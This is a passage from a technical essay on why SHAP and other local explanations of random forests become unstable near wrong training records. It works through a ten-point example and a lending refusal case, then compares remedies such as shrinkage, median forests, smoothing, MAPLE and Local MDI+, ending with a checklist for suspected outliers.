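Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola treat instability as a defect for two reasons. An explanation that is valid around an input should stay roughly the same nearby, and only a stable explanation can be used in place of the model to predict its output for similar inputs. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) also make stability a condition for trust, though they tested only neural networks.

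Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, state stability as an axiom that limits how much an explanation can change per unit of distance near any input. A forest's SHAP values violate this axiom at every threshold where they jump. Elsewhere they satisfy it, but perhaps only over a tiny distance. At x = 5.6 in the ten-point forest, the axiom holds for moves shorter than 0.1.

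Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, doubt that a changing explanation is always the fault of the explanation method. They sketch three neighbouring inputs with very different counterfactuals. Two differ because the inputs lie close to different parts of the decision boundary, and the third differs because the classifier is erratic there. In both cases, the instability may only reflect how the boundary varies locally. They also point out that a method giving every input the same explanation, however wrong, would score as perfectly stable.

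The index that Sengupta and colleagues propose has this weakness too. It equals 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation, so a method whose explanations never change gets the top score of 1. They present the index as an addition to tests of faithfulness, which such a method would fail. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) also notes that smoothing can make explanations less sensitive without keeping them faithful.

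The two positions are compatible if they are about different claims. The ten-point forest's prediction falls from 21.4 at x = 5.6 to 11.0 at x = 5.4, so an accurate explanation of the forest has to change too. But a user who takes the explanation at x = 5.6 as a guide to similar inputs will be wrong about x = 5.4.

### Why SHAP values move with the model

Part of the disagreement can be settled for SHAP values, which can be stable only if the model is. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give the argument in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (an explanation card accompanies an explanation and describes how far it holds). SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so if each SHAP value φ_j changes by at most ε_j within a region, the prediction there can change by at most the sum of the ε_j. When the prediction of a model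 with d features jumps by J, at least one SHAP value must therefore jump by J/d or more. The jump of 10.4 at x = 5.5 falls entirely on one feature. If ten features shared it, at least one SHAP value would still change by 1.04 or more.

The reverse does not hold, since SHAP values can jump inside a single leaf, where the prediction is constant. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and several other methods are probably stable if the model is probably smooth around its inputs. Because this guarantee is probabilistic, a spike in the model's predictions that few inputs reach barely weakens it, but the guarantee is of little use to a person whose case falls inside the spike.

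Günther and colleagues illustrate unstable SHAP values with a forest that predicts heart disease using 100 trees of unlimited depth. They plotted the SHAP value of age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. Even among patients of the same or nearly the same age, some values were positive and others negative.

However, these neighbours may not have been very similar. For another patient in the paper, the 50 nearest neighbours ranged in age from 29 to 62 and in cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from real differences between patients. The paper also includes no check for outliers.

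### How much one explanation rules out

A companion paper by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, studies what an explanation adds to the prediction. The user starts with a set of models that could be the real one, such as all decision trees. Knowing the prediction for one input narrows this set to F_predict, and knowing the explanation narrows it further to F_explain. The explanation is informative if

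$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0.$$

Here S is a random sample of inputs, and the bar restricts each model to its predictions on that sample. So there must be some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation rules out a pattern of predictions that was possible before.

An explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative. For example, a gradient of zero rules out every tree with a threshold exactly at the input, but the remaining trees can still produce any predictions on the sample that the excluded trees could.

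They prove that marginal SHAP values are also uninformative if the model could be a tree of any depth. An input's SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with it. With continuous features, randomly drawn inputs almost never share an exact value. A deep enough tree can give each of them its own tiny leaf, predict anything there, and still produce the same SHAP values for the original input.

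A user cannot tell from a SHAP value alone whether a high prediction is confined to a narrow spike or extends over half the range. In the ten-point example, the forest predicts 21.4 at x = 5.6, and the SHAP value is 13.5. A model that predicts −5.6 below x = 5.5 and 21.4 above it would give the same two numbers at that point. At x = 9, however, that model predicts 21.4 and the forest about 9.

For trees of any depth, rules with exceptions are also uninformative, as are counterfactuals that might not be the nearest. Rules without exceptions and guaranteed nearest counterfactuals are informative because each fixes the predicted class throughout a region.

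SHAP values become informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so a large enough sample can use them all and leave no freedom to adjust the SHAP values. This helps little with an ensemble, because 500 trees of depth 6 could have a depth of 3,000 when written as one tree, and the proof would then require a sample of about 2^3000 inputs. Without a known depth limit, collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the negative results for SHAP hold for any finite number of them.

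The definition is strict because it counts only what the user can exclude with certainty. Training does not produce arbitrary trees, and a user who considers erratic shapes unlikely could still learn something from a SHAP value. Günther and colleagues leave such reasoning to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

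### What a stability guarantee adds

In the paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values become informative, even for trees of any depth, if they come with a guarantee of stability. The guarantee names a region around the input and a limit ε_j on how far each SHAP value can move within it. The theorem covers models with outputs between 0 and 1 and has two conditions. The region must contain a positive share of the data, and the limits must satisfy

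$$\sum_j\varepsilon_j<f(x_0)\quad\text{or}\quad\sum_j\varepsilon_j<1-f(x_0),$$

where x₀ is the input. These conditions are easy to meet without telling the user much. If the prediction is 0.8, limits that add up to 0.7 are enough, although the predictions in the region could then be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. For a lender that approves applicants at 0.5 or above, the limits would have to add up to at most 0.3 to ensure that everyone in the region is approved. With ten features, that is 0.03 each on average.

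The proof uses the guarantee only to bound how much the prediction can change. A lender could therefore provide the same kind of information without SHAP values, by stating how much the prediction varies among similar applicants.

A guarantee can also hold inside a spike. Between x = 5.5 and x = 6.5, the SHAP value in the ten-point forest varies by only 0.4, so a card could correctly list that region as stable. The region's narrowness would be the only warning. Extending the region down to x = 5 would raise the variation to more than 10.

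The cards check less than the theorem requires. The guarantee has to hold for every input in the region, but the SHAP card shows only the values of 50 neighbours and how their predictions change as one feature varies at a time. A spike away from all these inputs would not appear on the card.

### A refusal caused by one wrong record

How much a spike matters depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a lender uses a forest of fully grown trees to predict each applicant's probability of repaying, and approves those at 0.5 or above. The average prediction is 0.80. One applicant should get 0.76, but the training data contain a very similar borrower whom the lender wrongly recorded as defaulting.

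About 63% of the trees have this record in their bootstrap sample. If they all predict 0 in the same small box around it, and the applicant falls inside, the forest's prediction drops from 0.76 to 0.28. The model has four features, and the box's range on each one contains a tenth of the background data, so the SHAP values divide the drop almost equally among the features.

| Feature | SHAP value without the error | SHAP value with the error |
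|---|---|---|
| Debt | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Length of residence | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Age of oldest account | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Income | 0.02 | −0.10 |

### Debugging the model

A developer looking for faults can trust these values because they describe the forest correctly. The sudden change at the edge of the box is a useful clue that a smoother explanation might not show.

But SHAP scores features, and the error is in a single training record. The developer might see −0.12 for length of residence and remove that feature. If the trees then isolated the record using the other three features, the same error would give each of them about −0.16. The SHAP values show that something is wrong, but the developer has to search the training data to find the record.

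### Giving reasons for the refusal

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, governs the reasons US lenders must give when they refuse credit. The CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, says these must be the principal reasons. It does not set a number, but considers more than four unlikely to be helpful.

America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), its guidance on refusals by complex algorithms, but the withdrawal did not repeal the regulation.

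According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the requirement for faithful explanations also has a legal basis. A notice listing all four features would describe this model accurately, because each lowered the applicant's score.

The spike does not affect that accuracy, but the refusal is unjustified because the applicant's length of residence did not make repayment less likely. Someone with the same debt, income and credit history, but a length of residence just outside the box, would get 0.76 and be approved.

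Seeing the data might not reveal the problem either. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from January 1, 2027, banks will have to show customers the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct errors. This applicant would probably find nothing to correct, because the error is in another borrower's record.

### Advising the applicant what to change

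Advice is less reliable here than stated reasons are. The nearest counterfactual is just outside the closest side of the box, so it might require a slightly longer or shorter residence. Either change would restore the prediction to 0.76, but neither has any bearing on repayment. If the lender corrected the record, the applicant would not have to change anything.

A spike that causes approvals is worse for the person who follows the advice. In the earlier lending example, applicants could qualify by moving x into the outlier's spike, but they would lose the approval once the lender fixed the data.

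Laugel and colleagues propose a check for counterfactuals that are artefacts of the model. A counterfactual passes if a chain of closely spaced inputs, all with the same predicted class, connects it to a training record that the model classifies correctly. In their example with iris flower data, 17.8% of the counterfactuals failed. The check finds artefacts in empty regions, but not those that a wrong record creates. A counterfactual inside a spike can pass because the spike contains the outlier, which counts as correctly classified when the model reproduces its recorded label.

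Explanation cards could help, because they give the range over which the advice holds. In one example from a German credit dataset, the advice is to open a savings account with 100 DM. The advice remains valid for larger savings, but only if the applicant does not open a checking account. For the ten-point lender, a card would show that the advice fails above x = 6.5. However, Günther and colleagues read these ranges from the leaves of a single decision tree, and the ranges are harder to find in an ensemble because it has many small cells.

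SHAP values are a poor substitute for this kind of check. In a boosted model for heart disease, age had a higher SHAP value for one patient's older neighbours, but raising that patient's own age lowered the predicted risk. Changing age can also change the SHAP values of the other features, and those changes can outweigh the change in age's own SHAP value.

### Drawing conclusions about borrowers

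A researcher who wants to know what makes people repay should not trust the explanation inside the spike at all. That explanation makes length of residence look harmful when it has no effect on repayment. Retraining with new random seeds would seem to confirm the finding, because the wrong record stays in the data.

Switching to conditional SHAP values does not fix the instability either. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* describes conditional values as "true to the data" and marginal values as "true to the model", but both explain the same predictions. With only one feature, the two are identical, so both give 13.5 at x = 5.6 in the ten-point forest.

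Comparing the SHAP values of two inputs is safer when both are far from the spike. Below x = 4, the outlier raises the ten-point forest's predictions by at most about 0.1. It lowers the SHAP values there by about 2.4 because it raises the average prediction, but the differences between them hardly change. These differences describe associations, which may not be causal.

### Who ends up inside a spike

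Few inputs fall near any particular outlier, but these can make up a larger share of the cases that need explaining than of all cases. Suppose 100 of a lender's 100,000 applicants fall inside spikes that lead to refusals, and the lender refuses 10% of the rest. Those 100 people are 0.1% of applicants but about 1% of the refused applicants, who must receive reasons.

Reviewers also tend to pick out odd-looking cases, which raises the share further. If they are five times as likely to examine a refusal caused by a spike as any other refusal, these cases make up about 5% of the reviews, nearly 50 times their share of the applicants.

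## Ways to reduce the noise and what they cost

Correcting a wrong record removes its spike, but someone has to find the record first, and a strange record may turn out to be correct. The other options are to make the model less sensitive to single points, to smooth the explanation, or to report the explanation in less detail. Of these three, only the first can make the prediction more accurate.

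### Shrinking small leaves

Larger leaves and smaller subsamples lower the spike caused by an outlier, but they also widen it and flatten narrow jumps that are real. In boosted ensembles, robust losses limit the outlier's influence.

Agarwal, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Shrinkage*, propose a gentler change. Their method keeps every cut of a finished tree and pulls each leaf value towards the averages of the larger groups that the leaf came from. If t₀ is the full training set and t₁, …, t_L are the successively smaller groups on the way to the leaf, the new prediction is

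$$\hat f_\lambda(x)=\bar y_{t_0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\bar y_{t_l}-\bar y_{t_{l-1}}}{1+\lambda/N(t_{l-1})}.$$

N(t) is the number of training points in group t, and λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. With λ = 10, a cut in a group of 500 points keeps 98% of its effect, while a cut in a group of five keeps a third. Shrinkage therefore barely changes a real jump with plenty of data on both sides, but it removes most of a jump that rests on a few records.

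In the ten-point example, the node averages from the root to the outlier's leaf in the single fully grown tree are 7.9, 12.8 and 30. Shrinkage with λ = 10 lowers the prediction at that leaf from 30 to 16.1. With the same shrinkage, a tree grown on clean data would predict 6.2, so the outlier's effect falls from 24 to 9.9. But the outlier now also raises the prediction at each of the other nine training points by between 1.2 and 2.2, because shrinkage pulls those predictions toward averages that include the outlier.

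Shrinkage did not reduce accuracy on any of the 16 datasets in the paper. For trees with 15 leaves, it raised R² (the share of variance explained) by an average of 9.8% in the regression tasks. The paper also reports that shrinking each tree in a forest made the SHAP values more stable. Shrinkage is one of the few changes to the model whose effect on explanations has been tested, although the experiments did not isolate the effect of an outlier.

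### Taking the median of the trees

A regression forest can output the median of its trees' predictions instead of the mean. Kaandorp and Dwight (2018), in *Data-Driven Modelling of the Reynolds Stress Tensor using Random Forests with Invariance*, used the median in a forest that corrects turbulence simulations. Single trees gave highly irregular predictions in small regions of the flow. Regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, partly fixed this but made the predictions worse elsewhere. The median worked better. They still had to smooth the result with a Gaussian filter, because the flow solver needs derivatives of the forest's output, which changes in steps.

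Their evidence consists of plots of predictions. Their trees predict coefficients that multiply other quantities, so one tree can produce a value far outside the range of the training data. A median works well against a few such trees, but a wrong training record is a somewhat different problem, because an outlier in the training data can affect most of the trees.

In the ten-point example, the outlier is in-bag for 65% of the bootstrap trees, and all of those predict 30 at x = 6, so the median is 30 too. Between x = 5 and x = 5.5, only 24% of the trees predict 30, and the median is 5. The table compares the bootstrap forest with one that grows each tree on four of the ten points, drawn without replacement.

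| Values of x | Bootstrap, mean | Bootstrap, median | 40% subsamples, mean | 40% subsamples, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5.5 | 11.0 | 5 | 11.6 | 5 |
| 5.5 to 6 | 21.4 | 30 | 15.4 | 7 |
| 6 to 6.5 | 21.8 | 30 | 15.8 | 8 |
| 6.5 to 7 | 12.6 | 7 | 13.2 | 7 |

With the bootstrap, the median makes the spike narrower but higher, and the forest predicts exactly what a single fully grown tree would. With 40% subsamples, the outlier is in-bag for fewer than half the trees and raises the median by at most 2. Its size no longer matters either, so the medians in the table would be the same if its target were 300. For fully grown trees, the median therefore removes a spike at its centre only if the subsample fraction is below one half.

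Training each tree on a subsample reduces accuracy somewhat, because the tree has fewer points to learn from. With 40% subsamples, the median forest is off by 1 at both ends of the range. The drop in accuracy should be smaller in a large dataset.

Taking the median of the trees' predictions also keeps real jumps sharp. If the trees place a step at slightly different thresholds, their mean is a slope, but their median is a single step at the middle threshold. This helps when the true relationship has a jump, such as a benefit that starts at age 65, but it makes local explanations noisier when the relationship is gradual. On clean data, the median of the bootstrap forest rises in steps of 1, while the mean rises in steps of about 0.6 and 0.4.

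A correct record of a rare event disappears along with the errors if it is the only one of its kind. Two matching records at nearly the same input, whether they are correct or repeat the same typing error, would survive 40% subsampling in a large dataset, because 64% of the trees would contain at least one of them.

### A clean majority

*Median of Forests for Robust Density Estimation* gives a condition under which the median is safe. The method divides the training data into S blocks that share no points, fits a forest to each block, and takes the median of the forests' outputs. An outlier is local to an input if it lies in the same cell as that input in at least one tree. One outlier can spoil only one block, so with k local outliers, most blocks are clean if

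$$S\ge 2k+1.$$

The median then lies between the outputs of two clean forests.

In the ten-point example, k is 1 and three blocks are enough. Suppose the first block holds the points 1, 4, 7 and 10, the second holds 2, 5 and 8, and the third holds 3, 6 and 9, with one fully grown tree per block. At x = 5.6 the trees predict 7, 5 and 30, so the median is 7. If the target at x = 6 had been 6 instead of 30, the median would have been 6.

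Counting only local outliers leaves more data in each block. Suppose 50 of 1,000 points are outliers, but no more than five are local to any one input. Eleven blocks of about 91 points are then enough to ensure that most blocks contain no local outliers. If all 50 could affect the same prediction, the same guarantee would require 101 blocks of about ten points.

The paper estimates densities using cuts that do not depend on the data. In a regression forest, an outlier in another cell can move the cuts, so k must also count any outlier that changes the prediction by doing so. With k counted this way, the majority argument also covers boosted models, where the trees' outputs are summed and their median is therefore not useful. The experiments covered density estimation and anomaly detection, so they give no direct evidence about regression or explanations.

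A forest's median prediction is harder to explain than its mean prediction. TreeSHAP can average the trees' SHAP values because the forest's prediction is the average of the trees' predictions, but this doesn't work for a median. In the forest with 40% subsamples, the trees' SHAP values at x = 5.6 average about 7, but the SHAP value of the median prediction is about 1.4. A user who switches to the median therefore needs a slower, general-purpose version of SHAP, which usually adds sampling noise.

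### Smoothing the SHAP values

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues leave the model alone and average SHAP values over neighbouring inputs. Their Smoothed SHAP value for feature j is

$$\tilde\phi_j(x)=\frac{\sum_i d(x_i',x)\,\phi_j(x_i')}{\sum_i d(x_i',x)},\qquad d(x',x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x'-x\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The x′ᵢ are inputs from the reference data, and the bandwidth σ sets how far away an input can be and still count. They prove that moving the input by a distance δ changes the smoothed value by at most

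$$\delta\,\bigl(\max f-\mathbb E[f]\bigr)\,h(\sigma^2),$$

where h shrinks as σ grows and becomes infinite as σ approaches 0. An outlier weakens this guarantee by raising the highest prediction. In the ten-point forest, the difference in brackets is about 14 with the outlier and 4 without it.

The next table shows the method applied to the bootstrap forest with the usual mean, assuming many reference inputs spread evenly over the range. With clean data, every smoothed value in the table would be within about 0.1 of zero.

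| Bandwidth σ | SHAP value at x = 5.4 | SHAP value at x = 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 3.1 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

With σ = 1, the difference between the SHAP values at the two inputs falls from 10.4 to 1.3, but both values are still far too high. Increasing the bandwidth makes the explanation more stable but also makes it describe inputs other than the one in question. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues call this a trade-off between bias and variance. Smoothing also biases explanations at inputs that the outlier hardly affects. At x = 4.4, where the outlier raises the prediction by only 0.5, smoothing with σ = 2 changes the SHAP value from −3.2 to 0.1.

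Smoothing the explanation leaves the prediction distorted, so the two no longer match. At x = 5.6, the smoothed value of 7.0 and the average prediction of 7.9 add up to 14.9, but the forest still predicts 21.4. If a lender refused someone because of a spike, smoothing would make the stated reasons milder without changing the refusal. The sliding-window slopes described earlier have the same weakness.

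Smoothing also blurs real jumps, spreading about 84% of the change over a distance σ on either side of the threshold. Using a separate bandwidth for each feature, as Ghalebikesabi and colleagues allow, helps. They suggest a bandwidth near zero for fixed features such as age, and a larger one for features that vary or are hard to measure, such as body weight. This would keep a jump at age 65 sharp, but it would also keep the edge of a spike along the age axis sharp.

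Smoothed values may be most useful alongside the originals. In census data, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues looked at a 42-year-old who had a high income, though the model put the probability of that at only 9%. The ordinary SHAP value was positive for age and negative for education, and smoothing reversed both signs. The model had treated this person differently from similar people, which is a good reason to look more closely. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues demonstrated the method on predictions from tree ensembles but did not test it on known outliers.

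### Fitting lines in the forest's own neighbourhoods

With LIME, the user has to choose a neighbourhood. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) introduces MAPLE, which uses a forest to set it instead. MAPLE weights the training points much as the forest does when it predicts. It then fits a weighted linear model to those points, using only the features that matter most in the trees' first splits. The model's coefficients are the explanation. The linear model can also replace the forest as the predictor, so that the explanation and the prediction match.

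These neighbourhoods can also distort explanations near an outlier. The ten-point bootstrap forest gives the outlier 65% of the weight at x = 5.6. A line fitted to the recorded targets with the forest's weights has a slope of 8.8 there and −6.8 at x = 6.4, where the true slope is 1. LIME gave almost the same slopes with a half-width of 1.

At a real jump, most trees split in the same place, so the neighbourhood stops there and the fitted line misses the jump. Plumb and colleagues suggest checking for this by plotting the most influential training points. If they lie mainly on one side of the input, or change abruptly as the input moves, there is probably a jump nearby. The same plot could help identify an outlier, because a single record may hold most of the weight in a spike, whereas near a real jump the weight is usually spread over many records on one side.

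MAPLE's predictions were at least as accurate as a random forest's on seven of eight datasets. Plumb and colleagues also tested how well its explanations predicted a model's output at nearby inputs. For a support vector model, which is smooth, MAPLE had a lower error than LIME on seven of the eight datasets. In a wider neighbourhood, LIME did better on the three datasets with the most features. None of these tests measured stability or included a planted outlier.

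### Refitting the forest's cuts

*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) rewrites each tree as a linear regression with one variable for each cut. The variable records whether an input falls to the left of the cut, to the right, or outside the group being cut. The method then adds the original features as variables and refits the regression on all the training points, with a penalty on large coefficients. A feature's attribution is the sum of the terms that involve it, averaged over the trees.

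The penalty matters for outliers. With a common type, ridge regression, refitting only the cut variables gives exactly the hierarchical shrinkage described above, which shrinks cuts in small groups the most. Local MDI+ uses a related penalty. Large, well-supported jumps can remain because their cuts are still in the regression.

To test stability, Liang and colleagues trained five forests with different random seeds on each of 12 datasets. For each input, they counted how many different features appeared in the top 10% in at least one forest, then ranked the methods, with the fewest features as most stable. In forests with at least five points per leaf, Local MDI+ had an average rank of 1.17, compared with 2.42 for TreeSHAP and 2.92 for LIME. It also ranked first for gradient boosting. Ranks do not show how large the differences were, and agreement between seeds is weak evidence about spikes.

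Most of the gain in stability came from adding the original features, which let the regression describe gradual effects without steps. But as a result, the scores describe the refitted regression, not the forest. They need not add up to the forest's prediction, and they may give the wrong answer to a user who wants to know why the forest gave a particular output. Local MDI+ again did best when Liang and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked features were useful for predicting the target, but that test doesn't measure how well the scores explain the forest's output.

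Local MDI+ took a little longer to compute than TreeSHAP. For forests of 100 fully grown trees, it took between 0.07 and 0.15 seconds per input, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 seconds for TreeSHAP.

The closest test with outliers was run on the global method that Local MDI+ is based on. In *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025) replaced up to 5% of the training targets with extreme values and checked whether the truly relevant features still ranked highest. The rankings lost much less accuracy when the method used a Huber loss than with the standard version or TreeSHAP. Local MDI+ could also use a Huber loss, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

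### Reporting less detail

The easiest option is to leave both the model and the explanation method unchanged and show more of their output. This does not reduce accuracy, and it preserves real jumps. For the ten-point forest, a user could see the SHAP values for several neighbouring inputs.

| Input | SHAP value with the outlier | SHAP value from clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
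| 5.25 | 3.1 | −0.3 |
| 5.75 | 13.5 | 0.3 |
| 6.25 | 13.9 | 0.7 |
| 6.75 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 7.25 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The values rise and then fall back, which suggests a spike. At a real threshold, such as a benefit that starts at 65, they would usually rise and stay high. With many features, the user has to check several directions, and a narrow spike can fall between the inputs shown.

A lender could also give a range for each attribution, as the intervals of Zhu and colleagues do. If the range comes from retraining, its width depends on what changes between runs. Changing only the random seed would keep the SHAP value at x = 5.6 close to 13.5. Bootstrap samples of the training data would omit the outlier 35% of the time, and forests trained without it would give values near 0. The bootstrap range would be wide, but it would be a much better warning that the attribution depends on one outlier.

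The third option is to name the main features without ranking them. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) rank one feature above another only if every model with a sufficiently low error gives that order. In their first example, they trained five neural networks on simulated data in which two features were equally important for the input being explained. Averaging the explanations put one of the two clearly ahead, at 4.65 against 3.90, but the second most accurate network gave the opposite order. Their rule therefore doesn't rank these two features against each other, but it ranks both above the other two.

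Laberge and colleagues extend this method to random forests and apply it to explanations of real data. The method protects against arbitrary differences between models, but less well against an error they share. If every accurate forest is trained on the same wrong record, they may all give the same false reason. In the earlier lending example, an unranked list would still include length of residence, which has nothing to do with repayment.

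### What to do about a suspected outlier

Someone who suspects that an outlier has distorted an explanation can work through these steps.

1. Rerun the explanation with the same model and the same background data. If it changes, fix the explanation method's sampling noise first.
2. Look at the individual trees of the forest. At x = 5.6, their predictions have a standard deviation of 11.7, compared with 0.6 on clean data. Kaandorp and Dwight also found that trees often disagreed strongly where the forest's prediction was poor.
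3. Compare the explanation with those of neighbouring inputs and with what is normal for the predicted class. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) takes the median contribution of each feature over correctly classified training cases as the normal level. It advises doubting a prediction if the contributions are far from that level or the trees' vote is not clear.
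4. Look for suspects among the training points with the most weight in the prediction.
5. Run the delete-and-refit test described earlier on the main suspect and a few ordinary points. If nothing stands out, try deleting similar suspects together.
6. Check the record at its source. If it is wrong, correct it, refit the model, and review any decisions that depended on the spike.
7. If the record is correct or nobody can tell, keep it and report the explanation both with and without it. If many predictions have this problem, try shrinkage, a robust loss, or a median with subsamples below one half, and check both the accuracy and the explanations again.
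8. Smooth the explanation only if a summary of the neighbourhood is useful in its own right. State the bandwidth, and show the original explanation next to it.
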